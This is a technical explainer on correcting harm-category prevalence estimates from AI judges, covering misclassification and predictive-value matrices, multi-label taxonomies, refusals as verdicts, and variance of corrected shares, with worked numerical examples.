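# Correcting the category counts of AI judges: misclassification matrices for harm taxonomies with more than two categories

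## How a judge's errors distort the share of each harm category

An AI judge is a language model that reads and labels the outputs of another AI system. Developers use judges to find out how often a system produces harmful text, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of outputs. In its safety tests of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI uses grading models to check whether completions break its content policies. A harm taxonomy is the list of categories from which a judge chooses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for more than a dozen harm categories, including non-violent hate, threatening harassment, extremism and instructions for self-harm. A taxonomy used for counting also needs a benign category for harmless outputs.

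The judge verdict is the single category that the judge assigns to an output. If an output contains several harms, a rule must pick one. A category's raw share is the share of outputs that receive that verdict, and its prevalence is the share that actually belong to it. The two differ whenever the judge errs, unless the errors cancel. Statisticians call the difference misclassification bias. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier can be very accurate on single items and still produce badly biased totals.

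To measure the bias, human experts assign a category to a small number of outputs, and this reference label counts as true. The outputs that have both a judge verdict and a reference label form the validation sample. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used reference labels from two of its authors, who independently labelled every post in a collection from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the two (Cohen's kappa) was 0.813, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even careful reference labels contain some error. Only 2.7% of the randomly drawn posts were unsafe. Benign material dominates most such collections, which causes much of the distortion.

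### The correction for two categories

With only two categories, harmful and benign, two numbers describe the judge completely. Sensitivity is the probability that a harmful output gets the verdict "harmful", and specificity is the probability that a benign output gets the verdict "benign". Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is:

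prevalence = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from one line of bookkeeping, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out for students. Positive results come from two places, from true cases that the test detects and from healthy people whom it flags by mistake:

raw share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

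Solving this for prevalence gives the formula. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a raw share of 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw share. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from 32 people. The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to one, because a positive result is then equally likely for the sick and the healthy and contains no information about prevalence.

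*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI judges and works out the direction of the bias. The raw share is too high when the true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, this threshold is a true accuracy of 75%.

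### Four categories and the misclassification matrix

With K categories a judge can go wrong in many more ways. It can mistake hate for harassment, or harassment for hate, or either of them for something benign, each at its own rate. The misclassification matrix M holds all these rates. Its entry in row a and column b is

M(a, b) = P(judge says a | truth is b)

Each column of the misclassification matrix M corresponds to one true category and sums to one. With two categories, M has two free entries, the sensitivity and the specificity, but with four categories it has twelve.

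The following matrix uses invented figures to show a plausible pattern of errors. The judge makes few errors on benign outputs but often confuses harassment and hate, which have similar definitions.

| Judge verdict | Truth: benign | Truth: harassment | Truth: hate | Truth: self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Harassment | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hate | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
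| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Suppose that 90% of the outputs are truly benign, 5% are harassment, 3% are hate and 2% are self-harm. This list of prevalences is p. The list of raw shares, q, follows from the same bookkeeping as before, with one term for each true category:

q(a) = M(a, 1) p(1) + M(a, 2) p(2) + … + M(a, K) p(K)

or, in matrix notation, q = Mp. The next table carries out the multiplication. Its middle columns show, in percent of all outputs, where the outputs with each verdict come from.

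| Judge verdict | From benign | From harassment | From hate | From self-harm | Raw share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 86.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 87.85 | 90 |
| Harassment | 1.80 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 5.70 | 5 |
| Hate | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0 | 3.95 | 3 |
| Self-harm | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 2 |

The judge classifies 92.8% of all outputs correctly, but it overstates the share of hate by almost a third, self-harm by a quarter and harassment by a seventh. It understates the benign share by 2.15 percentage points, and its overestimates of the three harm shares add up to the same amount.

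The two-category formula can correct the total share of harmful outputs, but not how that total splits among harassment, hate and self-harm. When the three harms are combined into one category, the judge detects 85.5% of harmful outputs, has a specificity of 96%, and labels 12.15% of all outputs harmful. The formula returns (0.1215 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.855 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.10, which is the correct total.

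Another option is to run the formula once for each harm, treating hate, say, as one category and everything else as the other. The sensitivity for hate is 0.60. The specificity depends on the mix of outputs in "everything else". The judge labels 1% of benign outputs as hate but 25% of harassment, which averages out to a specificity of 97.8% in the example. If harassment rises from 5% to 10% at the expense of benign outputs, while hate stays at 3% and the judge's error rates for each category stay the same, the raw share of hate climbs to 5.15%. The formula with the old specificity turns that into 5.1%, so the statistics would show a rise in hate when only harassment had risen. A correction that uses each entry of M separately can attribute the extra "hate" verdicts to harassment.

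Current models show the same unevenness when compared with human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares three language models' labels with those of people who had sorted sentences into factual, mixed and writer's opinion. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 71.1%. All three agreed fairly well with people on factual sentences but differed a good deal on the other two kinds, and the pattern of errors varied from model to model. A single accuracy figure does not show these differences, and one judge's matrix cannot be used to correct another's counts.

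### Why rare categories tend to come out too large

The self-harm row shows the mechanism most clearly, because the judge in the example never confuses self-harm with the other two harms. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are truly self-harm. The judge recognises 160 of them and misses 40. It also labels 1% of the benign outputs as self-harm, and because there are 9,000 benign outputs, this small error rate adds 90 to the count. The judge therefore reports 250 self-harm outputs instead of 200.

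As a category becomes rarer, the judge misses fewer true cases but does not add fewer false ones. If self-harm made up 0.2% of outputs instead of 2%, with the difference going to benign, the judge would recognise 16 of the 20 true cases and add about 92 false ones, so the raw share would be more than five times the prevalence. If the other categories stay in fixed proportion to one another, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that this judge overstates self-harm when its prevalence is below about 4.4%.

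This effect has long been known in remote sensing, where analysts classify the pixels of satellite images to estimate how much land is forest, water or town. Czaplewski (1992), in *Misclassification bias in areal estimates*, warned that a small percentage of errors on a common type of land cover can lead to a severe overestimate of a rare one. He calculated that with 95% accuracy for both types, one that covers 10% of the area appears to cover 14%, and one that covers 90% appears to cover 86%. This error of four percentage points inflates the rare type by 40% but reduces the common one by less than 5%. Czaplewski also noted that many categories become rare as a classification grows more detailed, and the same holds for a harm taxonomy with a dozen entries.

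Online platforms measure much rarer content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model every day to estimate the share of views that go to content against its rules. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest normally publishes the raw figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured share. The judge in the example would be well past that point for self-harm, since its false positive rate is 0.92% and the measured share is 2.5%. Dobi and colleagues also report that their false positives are rarely innocuous and are mostly borderline cases. An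 inflated figure may therefore still track content that users dislike, though it no longer measures what the policy defines.

A judge can overcount one rare category and undercount another. Czaplewski made an exception for rare types that the classifier often misses, and *Architecture Matters* (2026) contains an example of each error in the same validation sample. An AI judge sorted 384 responses into seven categories and agreed with human labels 86.5% of the time. People put 16 responses in the category "correct with detection". The judge found all 16, but its precision of 0.485 (the share of its verdicts in the category that were right) implies that it put about 33 there, twice the true count. Another category, "uncertain correct", had 13 true cases. The judge found only two of them and used the category about five times, less than half the true count. The exact ratios are uncertain with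 so few cases, but the two errors run in opposite directions.

A judge's errors also distorted the counts in a simulation by Lee and colleagues. The judge graded 1,000 invented conference papers on a six-step scale and tended to drift towards the middle grades. It counted about 40 strong rejections and 43 strong acceptances, when there were 50 of each. The rare categories came out too small here because the judge misgraded few papers from the common middle grades as strong rejections or strong acceptances. Whether a category's count is too high or too low depends on how many outputs the errors add to it and how many they remove, so one needs the category's whole row and whole column of M to tell.

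### From verdict back to truth

M starts from the truth and gives the probability of each verdict. Someone who looks at an output with the verdict "hate" usually wants the reverse, the probability that it really is hate. The predictive-value matrix V contains these probabilities:

V(b, a) = P(truth is b | judge says a)

Here each column belongs to one verdict, and it sums to one because every output with that verdict has some true category. Bayes' rule connects the two matrices:

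V(b, a) = M(a, b) × p(b) / q(a)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are truly b and get the verdict a, as listed in the middle columns of the table above. The denominator is the raw share of verdict a. Of the outputs with the verdict "hate", 45.6% (1.80 / 3.95) are truly hate, 31.6% are harassment and 22.8% are benign. Although the judge labels 60% of true hate correctly, more than half of its "hate" verdicts are wrong.

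V depends on how common each category is, but M does not. When self-harm makes up 2% of outputs, 64% of the judge's self-harm verdicts are correct. When it makes up 0.2%, the same judge with the same M is correct in only 15% of its self-harm verdicts. Two validation samples from populations with different mixes of harm can therefore produce the same M, apart from chance differences, and very different values of V.

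### The names of the two corrections

Each matrix gives a way to correct the raw shares. The matrix inversion method estimates M from the validation sample and solves q = Mp for p. The predictive-value method estimates V and weights its entries by the raw shares, so that p = Vq. Several fields use both methods but call them by different names.

In epidemiology, the "matrix method" comes from a 1977 paper by Barron and the alternative from a 1990 paper by Marshall, according to *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013). Morrissey and Spiegelman named Marshall's version the "inverse matrix method" in *Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data* (1999). *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013) also calls Barron's method indirect and Marshall's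 direct.

| Field | Matrix inversion method (uses M) | Predictive-value method (uses V) | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | matrix method | inverse matrix method | Tang and colleagues |
| Epidemiology | indirect method | direct method | Nouri and colleagues |
| Remote sensing | classical estimator | inverse estimator | Czaplewski |
| Official statistics | misclassification estimator | calibration estimator | Meertens and colleagues |
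| AI evaluation | misclassification-adjusted estimator | conditional calibration estimator | Lee and colleagues |

The name "inverse matrix method" is misleading because it belongs to the predictive-value method, which, as Tang and colleagues note, involves no matrix inversion. The plain "matrix method" is the one that inverts M. The "inverse" estimator of remote sensing needs no inversion either. In both names, "inverse" fits the direction of the probabilities, which run from the verdict back to the truth. V is also not the inverse of M, since every entry of V is a probability, while the inverse of M in the example has negative entries.

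Papers also differ in how they lay out the matrix. Meertens and colleagues put the true categories in the rows, so their matrix is the transpose of M. Anyone who copies figures from a published confusion matrix should first check whether its rows or its columns sum to one.

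## Making every output fall into exactly one category

Both corrections require every output to have exactly one true category and receive exactly one verdict. The prevalences in p add up to 100% and each column of M sums to one only when this condition holds. Many harm taxonomies do not meet it because they allow one output to belong to several categories.

### Category counts and multiple labels in current taxonomies

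AILuminate, an AI safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, defines 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Each test prompt belongs to one category, but the response may be unacceptable under a different one or under several. Human annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category and need not say which. Researchers can use these labels to correct the total share of harmful outputs, but not to fill a misclassification matrix with one column per harm. In an earlier version, the developers still tried to make the categories mutually exclusive, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024).

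Llama Guard 4 is a Meta model that checks the prompts and responses of other models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for it, the same ones Meta used to train Llama Guard 3. If a text is unsafe, Llama Guard 4 returns a comma-separated list of all the categories the text violates. A comparable safety model, NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, also returns a list.

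*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled using 14 harm categories. The categories are not exclusive, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. The labels for hate speech and for discrimination have a correlation of 0.408. A pair counts as safe only if annotators find it free of risk in all 14 categories.

Llama Guard and BeaverTails both have 14 categories, but the lists differ. BeaverTails includes animal abuse and controversial topics, while Llama Guard includes defamation and the abuse of code interpreters. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a moderation system on BeaverTails, notes that some of the dataset's classes are broader and more subjective than those of MLCommons-style taxonomies. Expert labels made under one taxonomy therefore cannot be used to estimate M for a judge that uses another.

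The categories must also cover every output. A "safe" label serves as the benign category, but a harmful output may fit none of the listed harms. For example, none of the three taxonomies has a category called harassment, although AILuminate puts threats and psychological abuse under nonviolent crimes and sexual harassment under sex-related crimes. If experts find harmful outputs that no definition covers, the taxonomy needs another true category, "other harm", with its own column in M.

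### Three ways to count an output with several harms

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs contain harassment, 300 contain hate and 200 contain self-harm, and 150 outputs contain both harassment and hate. Then 850 outputs are harmful and 9,150 are benign. The table shows the true shares, in percent, under three ways of counting.

| Category | Priority rule, hate before harassment | Combination as its own category | Each harm counted separately |
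|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Harassment | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Hate | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Harassment and hate | – | 1.5 | – |
| Self-harm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 101.5 |

A priority rule ranks the harms, usually by severity, and assigns each output to the highest-ranked harm it contains. This narrows the lower categories. "Harassment" in the first column of figures means harassment without hate, so its share is 3.5% although 5% of outputs contain harassment. The same rule must apply to the judge and the experts. It is safest to have both record every harm they find and then apply the ranking in code. The first category in the judge's list cannot be used instead, because Meta's prompt for Llama Guard does not ask the model to order the categories.

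A priority rule also affects M. Suppose hate takes priority over harassment, and the judge detects each harm independently with a probability of 60% in outputs that contain both. It labels 60% of these outputs "hate". In 24% (0.4 × 0.6) it misses the hate but detects the harassment, and it labels the remaining 16% "benign". The 24% goes into M as hate mistaken for harassment, though the judge was right that the outputs contained harassment. If the share of hate outputs that also contain harassment later grows, the hate column of M can change even though the judge detects each harm as well as before.

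Treating the combination as its own category avoids this problem and loses no information. Adding the combination's share to the share for harassment alone gives the total for harassment, 3.5 + 1.5 = 5%. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of harms. Three harms can occur in eight combinations, counting the empty one, which is benign, so the full matrix has 56 free entries instead of 12. With 14 harms there are 16,384 combinations.

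Most possible combinations of categories never occur, but many do. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, used one dataset with 14 classes and 198 combinations. A few hundred expert labels cannot fill a matrix of that size. Moreo and colleagues point out that each combination also leaves fewer examples for the single classes, and that a system cannot predict a combination that was absent from its training data. They therefore group classes that tend to occur together and form combinations only within each group. A hundred classes in 25 groups of four give at most 400 combinations. For a harm taxonomy, it is usually enough to keep one or two frequent combinations and use a priority rule for the rest. If experts rarely assign one of two categories without the other, merging them may be simpler.

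### A separate correction for each harm

The third way is to decide separately for each harm whether an output contains it, and to apply the two-category formula once per harm. This needs no ranking and suits judges that return lists. The corrected shares can add up to more than 100%, as they should when harms overlap. In the table the excess is 1.5%, which is the share of outputs that the last column counts twice. Researchers can check the excess against the experts' labels in the validation sample, which show how many outputs contain more than one harm and how large it should be.

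Relins and Birks (2026) counted overlapping categories in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs*. A language model read 2,977 incident logs and looked separately for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Relins and Birks then reviewed 250 text segments and corrected each indicator separately, using the probability of each human label given the model's label. The correction lowered the share of incidents with any sign of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share for homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. The four corrected shares add up to 39%, but one incident can count under several indicators, so this sum is not the share of incidents that involve a vulnerable person.

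If the categories exclude each other, a total other than 100% is an error. In the earlier example, where harassment rises from 5% to 10% while M stays the same, the error arises because each separate correction uses the specificity measured before the rise.

| Category | True share | Raw share | Corrected separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 85 | 83.80 | 85.03 |
| Harassment | 10 | 8.60 | 10.07 |
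| Hate | 3 | 5.15 | 5.08 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 102.12 |

Nearly all of the excess comes from hate, whose false positive rate depends on the mix of the other categories:

f(hate) = [M(hate, benign) p(benign) + M(hate, harassment) p(harassment) + M(hate, self-harm) p(self-harm)] / [1 − p(hate)]

This rate is 2.2% when harassment makes up 5% of outputs, 3.5% at 10% and 5.9% at 20%, even though M is the same each time. Solving q = Mp with the full matrix gives the true shares in all three cases.

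Dividing the separate results by their total does not correct them. Hate would still come out at 5.0%, and the benign share, which was almost exactly right, would fall to 83.3%. Estimates that total 100% can also be wrong, because errors in different categories can cancel. When harms overlap, the false positive rate changes in the same way, but this is harder to notice because the total may exceed 100% anyway. Splitting "everything else" into the category that causes the confusion and the remainder can reduce the error. The M used to estimate hate would then have separate columns for hate, harassment without hate, and outputs with neither.

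Tests on exclusive categories also favour methods that treat all categories together. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 ways of estimating category shares on 40 datasets. With more than two categories, the most accurate group of methods handled all categories at once. Methods that corrected each category against all the others were not competitive, even when they used the best two-category methods. These tests used trained classifiers, not language models as judges, but a changing mix of categories causes the same problem for both.

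### Research on multi-label quantification

Quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates the share of each category in a collection instead of labelling single items. In multi-label quantification, an item may belong to no category, one or several, so the estimated shares need not add up to one. The main question is whether the estimate for one category should use the estimates for the others.

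Moreo and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets with between 6 and 983 classes. From each dataset they drew more than 10,000 test samples of 100 items. They varied the share of one class at a time, as far as the available examples allowed, and let the other classes vary with it. Related classes therefore rose and fell together, as they would in real collections. They compared systems that treated each class separately with systems that used the relations between classes when labelling the items, when correcting the counts, or both.

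The joint correction started with class-by-class estimates for many samples whose true shares were known. It then used these samples to fit a regression that predicted the full list of true shares from the full list of estimates. If a high estimate for one class tended to go with an overestimate of another, the regression could correct that overestimate.

Systems that treated every class separately did worst in almost all cases. The results for the multi-label version of the matrix inversion method are the most relevant here. With separate classifiers and separate corrections, the average error per class was 7.5 percentage points when the test samples resembled the training data and 9.0 points when they differed most. Adding the regression, while still labelling each class separately, lowered these errors to 1.9 and 4.8 points. There were exceptions, such as a small dataset called Medical,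 where the separate corrections did better when the shares had shifted a lot.

In the same experiments, correcting each class separately made the estimates worse on average than the raw counts from separate classifiers, which had average errors of 4.9 and 7.6 points. On the Birds dataset, with 17 classes and only 322 training items, correction raised the error at low shift from 2.3 to 15.4 points. On Tmc2007, with 21,519 training items, it lowered the error from 7.0 to 3.7. The likely reason is that a small dataset has too few examples of each rare class to measure the classifier's error rates accurately, and correcting with inaccurate rates can increase the error.

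The regression is hard to use with an AI judge when the validation sample is small. Moreo and colleagues set aside 40% of their training items for it, which in most of their datasets meant far more than a few hundred labelled items. The finding that related classes should share one correction still applies, and a matrix with a few combined categories can do this on a smaller scale.

An older approach by Levin and Roitman adjusts each classifier's probabilities so that they add up to the right count in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a significant improvement on the standard method for multi-label texts. Moreo and colleagues object that it pulls the estimates towards the training shares, which is a disadvantage for detecting change, and that it still treats every class separately.

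### Refusals, unreadable verdicts and "other"

A judge does not always return a valid category. It may refuse to process a disturbing text, give an answer the program cannot read, or return "other" when the taxonomy has no such category. Leaving out the outputs it fails to classify distorts the category shares if failures are more common for some categories. Suppose the judge refuses 0.5% of benign outputs, 5% of harassment, 10% of hate and 20% of self-harm. With the original prevalences, it refuses only 1.4% of all outputs, but more than a quarter of the refusals are self-harm. Among the outputs that remain, the true share of self-harm is 1.6% instead of 2%, and no correction limited to those outputs can recover the difference.

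The better solution is to count "no usable verdict" as a verdict. M then has one more row than columns, so five rows and four columns in the four-category example, and each column still sums to one. The experts must also label some outputs on which the judge failed, or the new row will be empty. Refusals and unreadable answers can have separate rows if there are enough of each.

The police study shows why unclear verdicts need their own row. Relins and Birks ran the model five times on each segment and used the label "uncertain" when the runs gave no clear result. Their reviewers could also choose "uncertain", so it was a true category too. For mental ill health, the reviewers upgraded 16 of the 62 uncertain labels to strong evidence. For homelessness, they upgraded only 2 of 50 and rejected or downgraded 43. Counting all uncertain labels as positives, or all as negatives, would have produced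 different errors for the two indicators.

With more rows than columns, there are more equations than unknowns. Because of chance differences between samples, usually no list of prevalences satisfies all of them exactly. Least squares chooses the p for which the predicted raw shares come closest to the observed ones, by making this sum over all verdicts as small as possible:

Σₐ [q(a) − M(a, 1) p(1) − … − M(a, K) p(K)]²

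A smaller case with only two true categories can be worked by hand.

| Judge verdict | Truth: harmful | Truth: benign | Observed raw share | Harmful share implied by this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 10.5% |
| Benign | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 10.6% |
| No usable verdict | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 11.1% |

If the harmful share is h, the first row requires 0.80h + 0.04(1 − h) = 0.12, so h = 0.08 / 0.76, or 10.5%. The other rows give slightly different answers, and least squares combines all three into an estimate of 10.6%. Rows count for more when their probabilities differ more between harmful and benign outputs, so the first two have the most influence and the row of failures, whose probabilities are only 0.09 apart, has little. Schumacher and colleagues describe the same approach for any number of categories, with the added constraint that the estimated shares sum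 to one.

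## Inverting the misclassification matrix

The matrix inversion method calculates which prevalences would produce the observed raw shares, given the judge's error rates. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted classify and count. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) traces the two-category version back to at least 1966 and its first use for quantification to 2001.

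### Deriving q = Mp

Every output has exactly one true category. The outputs with the verdict "hate" therefore divide without overlap into those that are truly benign, harassment, hate and self-harm, and the same holds for every other verdict a:

P(judge says a) = Σ_b P(judge says a and truth is b)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right equals P(judge says a | truth is b) × P(truth is b). The first factor is an entry of M and the second is a prevalence, so

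q(a) = Σ_b M(a, b) p(b)

This is the law of total probability. It gives one equation for each verdict, so K categories give K equations in K unknown prevalences. Together, the equations form q = Mp. If M has an inverse M⁻¹, a matrix that undoes multiplication by M, the solution is p = M⁻¹q.

The equation holds for any judge and any collection of outputs, as long as M contains the judge's error rates on that collection. Nobody knows those rates, because measuring them would require the true category of every output. In a separate line of their derivation, Damke and Hüllermeier replace them with the error rates from the labelled sample, which is the only step that requires an assumption.

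### The calculation in three steps

The first step is to count the validation sample. Suppose experts have labelled 650 outputs from a collection in which harm is more common than in ordinary use:

| Judge verdict | Truth: benign | Truth: harassment | Truth: hate | Truth: self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 384 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Harassment | 8 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Hate | 4 | 25 | 60 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
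| Total | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The second step is to divide each column by its total. The benign column becomes 384/400 = 0.96, 8/400 = 0.02 and so on, which gives the matrix M of the running example. Only 62% of this sample is benign, compared with 90% of the outputs to be measured, but this difference doesn't affect M because each column is divided by its own total.

The division gives the right rates only if the verdicts did not influence which outputs the experts received. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) warns that disproportionate sampling changes the rates observed within each true category. If the experts in the example labelled 100 outputs with each of the four verdicts, they would find about 62 cases of true hate, 46 of which had the verdict "hate". The judge would seem to recognise 74% of hate instead of 60%. The counts from such a sample need to be weighted before the division.

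The third step is to solve the equations. Any program for linear algebra can do this, and the inverse shows what the program does with each verdict:

| Estimated share | Benign verdicts | Harassment verdicts | Hate verdicts | Self-harm verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.050 | −0.239 | −0.055 | −0.262 |
| Harassment | −0.033 | 2.113 | −1.051 | 0.008 |
| Hate | −0.004 | −0.876 | 2.105 | 0.001 |
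| Self-harm | −0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.253 |

Multiplying the unrounded hate row by the raw shares of 87.85, 5.70, 3.95 and 2.50% gives −0.32 − 5.00 + 8.32 + 0.00 = 3.0%. The other rows give 90% benign, 5% harassment and 2% self-harm, so the calculation recovers all four true shares.

The large numbers in the hate row come from removing harassment from the hate verdicts. Leaving benign outputs aside, the harassment verdicts contain 0.60 of all harassment and 0.30 of all hate, and the hate verdicts contain 0.25 of all harassment and 0.60 of all hate. Subtracting 0.25/0.60 = 0.417 of the harassment verdicts from the hate verdicts cancels the harassment. It also removes some true hate, leaving 0.60 − 0.417 × 0.30 = 0.475 of all hate. Dividing by 0.475 restores the full amount, so the hate verdicts are multiplied by 1/0.475 = 2.11 and the harassment verdicts by −0.417/0.475 = −0.88.

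The coefficient for benign verdicts is tiny because the same subtraction removes most of the benign outputs that the judge wrongly labels as hate. The judge makes this error on 1% of benign outputs, and the subtraction removes 0.417 × 2%, or 0.83%.

Each column of the inverse sums to one, as each column of M does, so the estimates always sum to one. Damke and Hüllermeier mention totals other than one as a practical problem. When the categories are exclusive and M includes every verdict, such a total means the table or the arithmetic contains a mistake.

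### What must stay the same

The method assumes that, for every verdict a and every true category b, P(verdict a | true category b) is the same in the validation sample and in the outputs to be measured. The prevalences of the categories may differ by any amount. Lee and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible when the same judge with the same prompt labels both sets.

Work on quantification usually assumes a stronger condition, which Damke and Hüllermeier call prior probability shift. It requires the items within each category to be of the same kind in both sets, but allows the category sizes to change. Their example is a medical study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people, whose results researchers apply to the general population. Infected people are much rarer in the general population, but they should have the same symptoms as those in the study. If this condition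 holds, a judge with a fixed prompt has the same error rates in both sets.

The assumption can fail even if nobody changes the judge. Suppose harassment has two subtypes, open insults and veiled ones, and the judge misclassifies the veiled ones more often. The validation sample contains equal numbers of each. Developers then release a new version of the AI system that rarely insults people openly, so open insults make up only a fifth of its harassment.

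| Judge verdict | Open harassment | Veiled harassment | Validation sample (half open) | New version (one fifth open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Harassment | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Hate | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The judge treats each subtype as before, but the harassment column of M has changed. If the true shares are still 90, 5, 3 and 2%, the raw shares are now 88.15, 5.10, 4.25 and 2.50%. Correcting them with the old matrix gives 3.4% harassment and 4.2% hate, which increases the error in the harassment share from 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. The corrected shares would suggest that the new version had replaced some of its harassment with hate, when only the style of its harassment had changed.

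In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a large failure of this kind with real judges. Two language models answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two others judged whether the answers were correct. Fiedler summarised each judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The second judge had a larger gap, 0.53 against 0.18. In mathematics the gaps were smaller, and their confidence intervals included zero.

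Fiedler also shows that an error in the assumed rates changes the corrected share in proportion to 1/J, so the effect is largest for a weak judge. In one subject, using shared error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Developers comparing two AI systems should therefore check M separately on each system's outputs, at least until they have evidence that the rates agree.

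Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each group of outputs (short and long ones, for example), correcting the counts within each group, and adding up the results. This works if each output's group is known without expert help. The subtypes of harassment do not meet this condition. Splitting harassment into two true categories would create five unknowns for four equations, so the judge would also need a separate verdict for each subtype.

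### The covariance of the estimates

In practice, both M and q come from samples and contain random error. The delta method approximates the resulting error in p by treating all errors as small. A hat marks an estimate and δ its error, so that M̂ = M + δM and q̂ = q + δq. The estimate p̂ solves M̂p̂ = q̂, which means

(M + δM)(p + δp) = q + δq

Multiplying this out, cancelling Mp against q and dropping δM δp, the product of two small errors, leaves M δp = δq − δM p, or

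δp = M⁻¹(δq − δM p)

The term δM p is the sum of the errors in the columns of M, each multiplied by the prevalence of its category. Different columns come from different outputs, so their errors are independent. If the judged outputs are also separate from the validation sample, the covariances add up:

Cov(p̂) = M⁻¹ [Cov(q̂) + Σ_b p(b)² Cov(m̂_b)] (M⁻¹)ᵀ

Here m_b is column b of M, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Both kinds of covariance inside the brackets have the usual multinomial form for shares counted in a random sample. If column b is estimated from n_b outputs, its entry for verdict a has variance M(a, b)[1 − M(a, b)] / n_b, and its entries for two different verdicts a and c have covariance −M(a, b) M(c, b) / n_b. For the raw shares, q(a) replaces M(a, b) and the number of judged outputs N replaces n_b. With two categories, the formula reduces to the variance that Lee and colleagues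 derive for the corrected accuracy.

With the 650 labelled outputs above and 10,000 judged ones, the standard errors are:

| Category | Corrected share | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 5% | 1.7 |
| Hate | 3% | 1.4 |
| Self-harm | 2% | 0.6 |

The standard error of the raw share of hate is only 0.2 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. About three fifths of the variance for hate comes from the benign column, although that column rests on 400 outputs and the others on 100 or fewer. Its contribution is

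0.90² / 400 × (0.876² × 0.02 + 2.105² × 0.01) = 0.00012

The prevalence enters squared, so an error in a rate for the most common category has the largest effect on the corrected shares. If the judge's true rate of labelling benign outputs as hate is 0.1 points higher than the estimate, the corrected share of hate will be about 0.2 points too high. Judging 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error for hate only from 1.41 to 1.34 points. Labelling another 400 benign outputs would lower it to 1.18.

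The errors for harassment and hate have a correlation of −0.8, because outputs wrongly moved out of one category mostly end up in the other. The two categories' combined share of 8% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error for either category alone.

The term for q̂ assumes that the 10,000 outputs are a random sample from a larger stream, so it is somewhat too large if developers only want to know the shares among those outputs. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman (2017), in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, point out that the existing variance formulas were inaccurate for this purpose.

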